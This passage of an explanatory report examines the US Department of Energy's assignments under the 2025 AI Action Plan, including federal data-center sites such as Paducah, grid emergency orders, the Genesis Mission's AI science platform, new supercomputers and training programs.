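# The US Department of Energy's Tasks in the 2025 AI Action Plan

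## What the July 2025 plan asked of the Department of Energy

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, sets out the Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence. Three presidential advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The plan recommends about a hundred actions for federal agencies under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Fourteen of the actions name the US Department of Energy (DOE).

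DOE makes energy policy, funds much of the government's physical science and looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the weapons and works to prevent their spread. Much of DOE's research happens at 17 national laboratories, most of which contractors run. Several of DOE's resources are useful for a federal AI plan. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing, lists the laboratories' Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore among the world's fastest supercomputers. The laboratories also hold large stores of scientific data, and DOE owns land on which data centers could be built. NNSA's staff know nuclear secrets that most outside testers are not allowed to see, and without that knowledge it is hard to judge whether an AI model's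 answer about a bomb is dangerous or merely wrong.

### From Order 14110 to the plan

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, had already given the secretary of energy a series of deadlines on AI. Within 120 days, DOE had to start a pilot program aimed at training 500 new AI researchers by 2025. Within 180 days, it had to publish a report on AI and the electric grid and open an office to coordinate AI work across the 17 laboratories. Within 270 days, it needed a plan for tools to test whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats.

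President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31. It gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". The OECD's page on Order 14179 wrongly attributes the revocation to that order as well; the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* cite section 2(ggg) of Order 14148. Order 14179 started a review of actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy, so DOE's earlier AI work did not end automatically.

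### Recommendations without money

The plan has less legal force than either order. An executive order directs agencies to act, while the plan's stated purpose is to "articulate policy recommendations", and each of its task lists is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". None of the tasks that name DOE has a deadline. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks the document as "enacted", which overstates its legal status, and notes that it applies mainly to government and not to companies. Where the administration wanted binding instructions, it issued them separately. On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed three executive orders, on ideological bias in AI that the government buys, on AI exports and on permits for data centers.

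The plan also doesn't provide money, because only Congress can appropriate funds. It mostly relies on programs that agencies already have. For manufacturing, for example, it lists small-business research grants, semiconductor research programs and Title III of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries important to national defense. The size of each DOE task therefore depends on the department's regular annual budget and how its leaders choose to spend it.

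### The fourteen actions

Three other bodies appear repeatedly in the list. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A "frontier" model or project is among the most advanced in general-purpose AI.

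| Task | DOE's role | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Shares | Intelligence agencies, CAISI, National Security Council, OSTP |
| Invest in new manufacturing technologies | Shares | Defense, Commerce, NSF, others |
| Invest in automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely | Shares; national laboratories help coordinate | NSF, NIST, others |
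| Set up secure computing for work with restricted federal data | Shares | NSF |
| Explore a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands | Member of a group | National Science and Technology Council (leads), Agriculture, Interior, National Institutes of Health, NSF, Cooperative Ecosystem Studies Units |
| Hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for flaws | Shares | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF, academic partners |
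| Support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | Shares the lead | NIST, NSF, other science agencies |
| Invest in testbeds, where researchers try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings | Shares | NSF |
| Bring more agencies into PermitAI, a project that applies AI to environmental reviews | Runs the project | None by name |
| Support industry-driven training for jobs in AI infrastructure | Shares | Labor, Education, Commerce, NSF |
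| Expand research training at the national laboratories | Leads | None; community and technical colleges as partners |
| Develop measures to protect technology from adversaries | Coordinates with the leads | Commerce and State (lead), National Security Council, NSF |
| Write a technology diplomacy plan for an alliance on AI | Coordinates with the lead | State (leads), Commerce, Defense |
| Recruit leading AI researchers into government | Shares | NIST, CAISI, Defense, intelligence agencies |

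DOE alone leads only one of these actions, research training. It covers educators and students from undergraduate to postgraduate level, and also aims to move existing workers into AI jobs. It has no target comparable to the 500 researchers in Biden's order. In nine other rows, DOE shares the work with at least one other agency, usually with no division of labor. When four or five departments share a task with no due date, it is hard to hold any one of them to it.

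The wording also varies in strength. Agencies should "invest" in testbeds and "establish" secure computing, but only "explore the creation of" a genome-sequencing program.

Surprisingly, only three of DOE's fourteen actions fall under infrastructure, the pillar about power and construction, and they concern permitting software and training. Eight belong to the innovation pillar and three to diplomacy and security. The four recommendations on the electric grid name no agency. One of them calls for preventing the "premature decommissioning" of important power plants, and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act already lets DOE order a plant to keep running in an emergency. A recommendation to open federal land to data centers is directed only to "agencies with significant land portfolios". DOE is one of these, and it later offered sites of its own.

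The plan gave DOE no lead role in classified computing. The White House assigned the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to write standards for high-security data centers. Federally funded research centers, which include most DOE laboratories, may help "as appropriate". The plan also recommended that agencies make more use of classified computing but did not name anyone to lead that effort, although DOE's weapons laboratories have done classified work on supercomputers for decades.

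NSF provides computing for ordinary researchers through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing time, data, models and training for scientists and teachers who could not otherwise afford them. Congress ordered a study of the idea in a 2020 law. Biden's order then required NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days and other agencies to report what resources they could contribute. NSF opened the pilot in 2024. The plan recommends bringing in more technology companies and building a "lean and sustainable" operation to run NAIRR. None of its NAIRR actions names DOE, though the department's supercomputers are an obvious resource to share.

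CAISI leads the testing of frontier models for national security risks. It is to work with agencies that have "relevant expertise" in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. NNSA fits that description well, but the action does not mention it by name.

### What changed from Biden's order, and what stayed

Biden's Order 14110 called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and set eight principles, which covered workers' rights, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, among other things. The plan's first aim is to win a race for global dominance. It also promises benefits for workers and vigilance against misuse and theft, but it treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. For DOE, the clearest change is on climate. Biden's order grouped several of the department's tasks, including the grid report and new permitting tools, under resilience to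 climate change and an "equitable clean energy economy". The plan rejects what it calls "radical climate dogma" and aims to increase the power supply for data centers.

Much of the work in Executive Order 14110 carried over into the plan, including testbeds, AI tools for environmental reviews, research training and the NAIRR pilot. The largest change in DOE's duties concerns dangerous AI capabilities. The order required the secretary of energy to develop tools to detect nuclear, biological and chemical threats in the output of AI models, and guardrails against those threats. The plan still addresses them, but it puts CAISI in charge of this work and gives DOE a named role only in the general science of evaluation.

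### The January 2026 hearing

On January 14, 2026, almost six months after the plan's release, Kratsios testified about its progress as the only witness before a House Science subcommittee. His written statement, Kratsios (2026), *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, claimed "tremendous progress" in all areas and a move "from strategy to execution". He cited a request for public comment on regulations that hold AI back, a coming program for AI exports, support for nuclear power, and the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program to speed up research with AI. Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. It overlaps with several of the plan's science tasks, but Kratsios presented it as the main new item on the agenda since July.

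The House Science Committee's charter is more useful as a record because it links specific projects to specific recommendations. NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories and announced an operations center for NAIRR. It was also putting $75 million into open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. The charter listed no comparable step by DOE, even for automated laboratories, a task the two agencies share.

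During questioning, transcribed in *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026), Representative Vince Fong asked about the testbeds that the plan assigns to DOE and NSF. Kratsios praised testbeds, said that NSF had funded a few and wanted more, and mentioned NIST but not DOE. On AI training, he cited nearly $100 million in awards from the Labor Department. When Representative Suzanne Bonamici asked about the AI Workforce Research Hub, which the plan would create in that department, he replied that he was not familiar with it.

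Kratsios was clearer about funding. Representative Scott Franklin noted that the House had just passed a spending bill with $8.4 billion for DOE's Office of Science, which pays for much of the laboratories' research, and almost $1.8 billion for demonstrations of new reactors. Kratsios called full funding of the Genesis Mission the administration's biggest priority at DOE, and he also wanted the money for small reactors to continue. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, went further than the plan's text by arguing that the effort to widen access to computing should build on DOE's three supercomputers.

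Some of the less prominent actions, such as the one on manufacturing, came up only indirectly. In December 2025 the administration had ended a Commerce Department award for a semiconductor institute in Durham, North Carolina. The institute was to use AI to improve chip production and had attracted more than 120 partners. Representative Valerie Foushee put the lost investment at $285 million and pointed out that the plan calls for just this use of AI. Kratsios did not know the details. The award was not DOE's, so its cancellation is weak evidence about the department's share of the manufacturing task, but it shows that a project could match the plan and still lose its funding.

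Technology protection received somewhat more attention. Kratsios named DOE among the agencies whose research foreign actors had tried to infiltrate, and he pointed to research security guidance that the Defense Department had issued a few days earlier. That guidance is close to the plan's idea of shielding basic research, but it is one department's policy, while the plan describes joint measures. Nobody raised genome sequencing or the diplomacy plan, which is meant to persuade allies to adopt matching export controls. The export program that Kratsios promoted is meant to sell American AI abroad.

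Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) focuses on Democrats' doubts that the government had the staff to carry out the plan. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told Kratsios that NIST had fired more than 400 employees and that NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios responded by citing the Tech Force, a new program to bring technologists into government temporarily, and said more than 35,000 people had shown interest in it. He treated the cuts as a separate matter. Neither man gave a figure for DOE, which the plan also names as a recruiter of AI researchers.

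The administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget by 28% for 2026, but McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, reported that Congress was about to keep it roughly level. The plan had support from both parties. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed its broad goals but objected that it did too little about the risks of AI. Kratsios thought that evaluators already focused too much on a handful of frontier models, and he wanted NIST to work out how to measure the smaller, specialized models that most industries would use.

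## Power, permits and federal land for data centers

The government was offering its land for AI data centers before the plan. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed DOE and the Defense Department each to identify at least three suitable sites, by February 28 if possible, then invite bids by March 31 and announce winners by June 30. It also set targets for developers to start building by January 1, 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027.

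The main condition required a company with a data center on one of these sites to procure enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour, from sources that could deliver to the site. This is much stricter than annual matching, which lets surplus solar power at noon offset gas power at midnight. "Clean" power included nuclear power and power from fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

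Developers also had to pay the market value of the land and all other costs, including eventual demolition. They had to let the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, help assess the risks of models developed on the site, and plan to offer spare computing time to small firms. Many of these terms applied only to the extent that the two departments thought them consistent with national security or the public interest.

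### The permitting order of July 23, 2025

Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, then revoked all of it on the day the plan came out and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's stated reason, in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), was that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

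The new order kept the offer of federal land. DOE and the Interior Department are to authorize data centers on sites they identify, after consulting industry and the Commerce Department. But the order set no minimum number of sites and no dates for leasing them, and it dropped the clean power rule, the model assessments and the computing time for small firms. Its list of favored power equipment includes gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run on demand. Wind and solar aren't on the list, although the order doesn't forbid data centers from using them.

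Most of the text is about faster permits, and much of it applies to private land too. A project can qualify in any of four ways:

- Its sponsor commits at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of energy, defense, commerce or the interior designates it.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exemptions that could help qualifying projects, and directed the White House's environmental council to coordinate new ones. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a review. The order also directed the Environmental Protection Agency to ease rules under air, water and waste laws, and wildlife agencies to assess common construction work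 for ten years at a time instead of project by project. The Commerce Department was to organize loans, grants and tax incentives, whereas Biden's order had made developers pay all costs.

PermitAI, DOE's contribution to faster reviews, predates the order. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which builds it for the department, started by collecting old environmental reviews into a machine-readable library. The first version held more than 28,000 documents from about 2,900 projects. An official reviewing a new power line can use the search tool to find how earlier reviews handled the same bird species or river crossing. Another tool sorts public comments by topic, which is tedious work when thousands arrive.

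Drafting is harder to automate, because a review must be accurate about the particular place and withstand legal challenges. In February 2026 the laboratory and OpenAI published DraftNEPABench, a test in which specialists graded sections of environmental reviews written by AI agents, and estimated that such agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. That gain is modest, and it doesn't shorten the fieldwork, consultation or lawsuits that often delay a project.

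### How a DOE site becomes a data center

DOE began in April 2025 with a nonbinding request for information that listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they would need to build there. On July 24, the day after the plan's release, it chose four. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* names them as Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. DOE said then that it could select private partners by the end of the year.

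DOE then issues a solicitation, which describes the land and asks companies for proposals. The first was for Idaho, on September 8, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Oak Ridge followed in October and Paducah in November. DOE wanted to move quickly in Idaho, with applications due on November 7 and its choice expected on December 19, according to a summary of the terms by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Projects had to be viable without direct government funding, though applicants could propose to share computing or sell power to the government.

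Selection gives a company only the right to negotiate a lease, which in Idaho's case was to cover the whole life of the project. Federal land saves the developer from having to find a large site with a willing owner, but the developer still has to arrange its power supply, and state utility regulators may have to approve the power contract.

### Paducah

The Paducah plant enriched uranium for weapons and power plants until 2013. The site already has transmission lines, water and fiber-optic connections, but it is badly polluted. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the cost of the cleanup at about $17 billion and its completion date at 2065. The work includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater.

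DOE announced its partners on July 29, 2026, about seven months later than it had hoped. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run the data center and the power company NextEra Energy to build and own the energy supply. The companies plan to invest more than $100 billion of private money. DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

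The campus would use 1.8 gigawatts (GW), enough for about 1.35 million homes by the rule of thumb in the Associated Press story. NextEra plans 2 GW of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy said that this capacity would exceed the campus's needs and that the surplus would help lower other customers' bills. But batteries only store electricity, so the gas plants would have only about 0.2 GW to spare with the data center at full load. If a large gas unit broke down, the campus would need batteries or the regional grid. Under Biden's order, these gas plants would not have counted as clean power without carbon capture.

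Two local utilities, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, would deliver the electricity, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve their agreement. In late August 2026, DOE was still working to complete and sign the lease, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The companies expect to finish construction in 2031, more than three years after the target date in Biden's order for data centers on federal land to be fully running.

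The other three sites have had mixed fortunes:

- **Savannah River:** NNSA chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of its own generation, first from gas and later from advanced reactors, as World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported.
- **Oak Ridge:** DOE received proposals but was turning them down as of August 2026, though it hadn't ruled out data centers there later.
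- **Idaho:** DOE invited applications in September 2025 and planned to choose a developer that December.

DOE's spokesman at Oak Ridge told Pounds that it wanted to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, in Ohio, and gave no other reason. Portsmouth was not one of the four sites of July 2025, yet DOE announced a project there in March 2026, before it named partners for Paducah or Savannah River. Three weeks before Pounds's article, DOE's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) had presented Oak Ridge as the next "American Energy Hub", a label that DOE gives to former weapons sites it wants to redevelop but that evidently doesn't guarantee a data center.

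DOE's Savannah River data center project was still at the planning stage in December 2026. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counted 12 data center projects along the river, including DOE's, with a combined power demand of about 6,325 MW. Newer cooling systems recirculate water, so the centers draw less from the river directly, but these systems use more electricity, and the power plants that supply it also need water. Academic experts cited in the article estimated the projects' total water consumption at 20 million gallons a day or more.

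### Stabilize, optimize, grow

New power plants take years to build, so the plan also covers the existing grid. It recommends keeping plants open to stabilize the grid, sending more power through existing lines, and adding new sources that run on demand. The plan didn't assign these steps to DOE, but the department had legal powers and money for all of them.

For the first step, DOE uses section 202(c) orders, which it once issued mostly for storms and heat waves. An order typically lasts up to 90 days, and DOE can renew it. On May 23, 2025, two months before the plan, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the 1,420 MW J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available, eight days before its owner, Consumers Energy, had intended to close it. A week later, he did the same for two oil and gas units, totaling 760 MW, at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. DOE renewed both orders in August and again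 in November. In December 2025, it issued orders for coal units in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit, Craig Unit 1, had broken down earlier that month, so its owners had to repair a unit they were about to retire.

DOE started its Speed to Power program in September 2025 to help with the other two steps. It asked companies and states to identify large transmission and generation projects that federal money or legal authority could speed up. In October, the department's loan office guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. New wires on an existing route can carry more power without disputes over new land. In November, the office lent Constellation $1 billion to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's output.

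A data center also has to connect to the grid. States have traditionally controlled how utilities connect their customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. On October 23, 2025, Wright used a rarely invoked power to propose that FERC regulate the connection of customers larger than 20 MW directly to the transmission system. These customers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Those that agreed to cut their use when power is short, or that brought their own generation, would have their connection requests studied faster. Wright asked FERC to take final action by April 30, 2026.

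State regulators objected that this would take over part of their job. In December 2025, FERC ruled in a narrower case that PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, had no adequate rules for data centers built next to power plants. It ordered PJM to write some, but did not settle the wider question of federal control.

### Do the emergency orders prevent blackouts?

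Critics argue that the 202(c) orders make customers pay for plants that nobody needs. Consumers Energy reported that keeping its Campbell plant open cost $80 million after power sales from late May to the end of September 2025, or roughly $600,000 a day. FERC allowed the company to recover the cost from customers across the northern and central part of the Midwest grid, not just in Michigan. In a report for environmental groups, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that keeping open all the large fossil-fuel plants due to retire by the end of 2028 would cost over $3 billion a year. That is an upper-end scenario, since DOE has not ordered every plant to stay open.

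Whether Campbell was needed is less clear. Consumers Energy had bought a gas plant to help replace it, and the regional grid operator had secured enough capacity for the summer of 2025 without it. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged DOE in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that a retirement planned years ahead is not an emergency. DOE's case is somewhat stronger for Eddystone, where PJM called on the units during a June heat wave, though this does not prove that they were needed to prevent a blackout.

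DOE's broader justification is a reliability study it published on July 7, 2025. The department modeled the grid in 2030, assuming that 104 GW of plants would retire. It counted 209 GW of new capacity, of which only 22 GW could run on demand. In the model, average outages rose from about 8 hours a year to more than 800, mostly when demand was high and there was little wind or sun.

The result depends heavily on what DOE counted as new supply. It included only projects at a very advanced stage, such as those with signed grid connection agreements, so its model had few additions after 2026, while data center demand kept growing until 2030. Critics objected that the model leaves out most of what developers would build in the four years after 2026, especially as shortages push prices up. The study is a reasonable warning about what happens if construction nearly stops, but a poor forecast. Because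 it modeled whole regions, it also can't show that a particular plant has to stay open.

The study also found that the risk of outages in 2030 would be 34 times today's level even if no plants retired, which weakens the case for relying on old ones. Even by DOE's numbers, most of the solution has to come from new supply, and in the short run that mainly means solar power and batteries. The Energy Information Administration, DOE's statistics office, expected solar and batteries to make up 81% of the capacity developers added in 2025. Solar panels produce nothing at night and most batteries run for only a few hours, as DOE points out, but the two can cover many summer peaks, and gas turbines ordered now may take years to arrive.

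The administration has made some of this new supply harder to build. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring the secretary's office to approve many routine decisions on wind and solar projects. On the day of the plan's release, DOE canceled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a roughly 800-mile transmission line that would carry power, much of it wind, from Kansas to states farther east. DOE said the project was unlikely to meet the guarantee's conditions and that the government did not need to support it.

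## AI for science: laboratories, data, computing and training

The national laboratories were already using machine learning when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which was meant to expand and better coordinate that work. Besides the pilot program to train 500 researchers, the order required the secretary of energy to open DOE's computers and testbeds to companies, universities and other agencies so they could build foundation models for science and energy. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that researchers can adapt to many tasks. In September 2024, DOE awarded $68 million to 11 projects on AI for science.

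In July 2024, DOE published a roadmap for a much larger program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). DOE would prepare the laboratories' data for AI training, build bigger AI supercomputers, develop safe and trustworthy models, and apply them to science, energy and national security. A bill by Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a mid-2026 analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says FASST never got past the planning stage.

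### The Genesis Mission

Trump revived most of FASST under a new name on November 24, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for research with AI. It has to provide:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
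- AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools
- programs for prediction, simulation and design
- foundation models for particular sciences
- secure access to public and private data
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

The order includes FASST's plans for data, computing and applications. It has no counterpart to FASST's work on trustworthy models, since its security rules protect the platform and its data, not the public from dangerous AI. However, DOE later included a safety and security team in the consortium that builds the models. The order also included no budget, whereas FASST's sponsors had asked Congress for one.

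The mission's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from a Department of Energy press release, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and not from the order issued the same day. Neither document defines productivity or gives a starting figure. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI reduces the work of writing them, so a rise in either would be poor evidence of more discovery.

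### One research cycle at Berkeley's A-Lab

The platform is supposed to link models, experiments and data in a loop. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has run a small version since 2023 at its A-Lab, where robots make inorganic powders, including possible battery materials. One cycle works like this:

1. Researchers pick a compound that computer calculations predict to be stable.
2. A model trained on published papers proposes ingredients, and another suggests a furnace temperature.
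3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and X-ray it.
4. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the predicted one to estimate how much of the sample is the intended compound.
5. If the share is below half, an algorithm uses data from the failed reaction to choose a new recipe, and the robots try again.

In *Nature* in 2023, the Berkeley team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, 37% of which produced their target. The feedback in step 5 improved the yield for nine compounds, including six that the first recipes had failed to make. Most of the successes therefore came from recipes based on the existing literature rather than on the lab's own results.

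Chemists led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the software had mistaken many known compounds for new ones. The robots could run experiments around the clock, but experts still needed to check the automated analysis.

Automated laboratories are no longer mainly a government technology. The Institute for Progress credits Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge with pioneering them for materials science but notes that startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised large sums. It advises DOE to choose areas where companies aren't already ahead. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory may have found one in microbes that live without oxygen. It is working with the company Ginkgo Bioworks on an automated laboratory for them.

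### The order's deadlines

Unlike the July 2025 plan, Order 14363 set deadlines, counted in days from its signing.

| Due | Task | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges | DOE published 26 on February 12 |
| February 22 | Identify available computers, storage and networks | In March, DOE listed 17 infrastructure partners for its science cloud |
| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | In late March, experts were still working on cybersecurity and user vetting |
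| July 22 | Review the capabilities of automated laboratories | The White House announced a challenge to build more of them, but the order didn't require DOE to publish the review |
| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | NNSA presented a test vehicle in June, and DOE demonstrated the platform in July |
| November 24 | Report to the president on the first year | DOE updated a public fact sheet that day; the order didn't require it to publish the report |

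DOE may have sent its list of challenges to Kratsios by the January 23 deadline. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) gives only the date when DOE made the list public. The order also called for an expanded list, with challenges from other agencies, about a month after DOE submitted its own. The White House announced such a list in July. The evidence on computers and data comes from a Department of Energy slide presentation, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), which may not cover everything DOE had finished by then.

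Whether DOE met the August deadline depends on what counts as a demonstration. NNSA used AI and supercomputers to design a flight test vehicle, Aires Tide, and built it with 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The vehicle may show that weapons engineers can work faster with these tools, but it doesn't show that a university chemist can use them.

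The July demonstration was more relevant to outside scientists. Oak Ridge had built a single sign-on that lets researchers use their own institution's account to reach resources at several laboratories. According to CDO Magazine, users will be able to use commercial frontier models, laboratory datasets and agents that run simulations, and to connect their own software. In February, Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil, who directs the mission, had promised a "minimum viable product" during 2026, according to FedScoop, and the system shown in July roughly fits that description. The director of Savannah River National Laboratory told FedScoop in July that he was still looking forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

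The 26 challenges range from fusion power to cleaning up nuclear waste. Some have measurable targets. DOE wants AI to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to halve the time it takes to deliver a nuclear plant. The Institute for Progress pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and recommended choosing a handful of the challenges. The White House instead added more in July, including childhood cancer and longer-lasting roads and buildings.

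### Supercomputers and company agreements

DOE had announced most of its new supercomputers before Trump signed the Genesis order. The dates below are the targets DOE and its partners gave at the time.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Early 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Late 2026 |
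| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | After Equinox |

DOE traditionally runs a competition and buys a supercomputer over several years, but some of these machines depend on a new kind of partnership. In the $1 billion partnership for Lux and Discovery, AMD and other companies supply hardware and capital, DOE hosts the machines, and the two sides share the computing time. Oracle and Nvidia have a similar partnership with Argonne. These partnerships get DOE new chips much sooner, but DOE gives up part of each machine's capacity.

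Scientists from outside the laboratories usually submit a research proposal to get time on DOE's computers and pay nothing if they publish their results. Doudna's computing center serves about 11,000 researchers. At Los Alamos, Mission is for classified weapons work and Vision is for open research. Teams that win Genesis awards also get access to the platform's computers and to AI models from its industry partners.

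DOE has signed memorandums of understanding with at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Such memorandums state what the parties intend to do together and normally don't commit either side to spend money. DOE also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members contribute computing power, expertise or tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. In return, members get access to DOE's data, staff and facilities. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that membership grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 in November 2026, and that industry's commitments total $2.5 billion.

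That figure isn't comparable to a federal grant of the same size because much of it consists of the companies' own products. Google's share, for example, includes $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, which presumably cost Google less to provide than a customer would pay. The Institute for Progress supports such partnerships as long as federally funded scientists benefit from the companies' resources and know-how in return for DOE's data and expertise. Order 14363 requires DOE to settle who owns the resulting inventions, including any from AI-directed experiments.

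### Making data usable, and keeping some of it secure

The best argument for DOE's role in data is the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model for predicting protein shapes, on that collection. Few other datasets are as orderly. Files from an old experiment may be in an obsolete format and lack units or instrument settings, and a model can't learn much from them until someone adds the missing information.

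DOE is building the American Science Cloud to catalog data, move them between laboratories and run models on them. One of the 26 challenges is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research. In November 2026, Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets "AI-ready" would still take "a huge amount of effort".

The plan asked DOE and NSF to set up secure computing for restricted data, and both had some experience with it. DOE and the National Institutes of Health led the part of the NAIRR pilot that dealt with sensitive data, and Oak Ridge already had a system for analyzing protected health records on its supercomputers. The American Science Cloud's design includes "secure enclaves", where approved users can analyze data without taking copies away.

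The clearest planned use is medical. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a project to use DOE's computers to train models on veterans' health records and genetic data, with the aim of detecting disease earlier. DOE and the Department of Veterans Affairs have worked together on these records since the 2010s, so the project partly continues earlier work.

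### Training

The plan assigned research training to DOE. Gil said in April 2026 that Genesis was also supposed to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. However, Order 14363 put the president's science adviser in charge of coordinating new fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, and set no deadline for doing so.

DOE announced its main new program on October 8, 2026, in *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). The department offered universities up to $100 million to train an initial group of about 100 doctoral students. The students are to learn both AI and a scientific field, do research both at a company and at a national laboratory or other DOE facility, and finish in four years. Only $20 million is for fiscal year 2027, and the rest depends on Congress.

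If the first group used the entire sum, the program would cost about $1 million per student. The program is also much narrower than the plan's task, though DOE has long-running internships for undergraduate and community college students. The fellowship could not have trained anyone by December 2026, because DOE was still briefing prospective applicants in November.

### Where the money comes from

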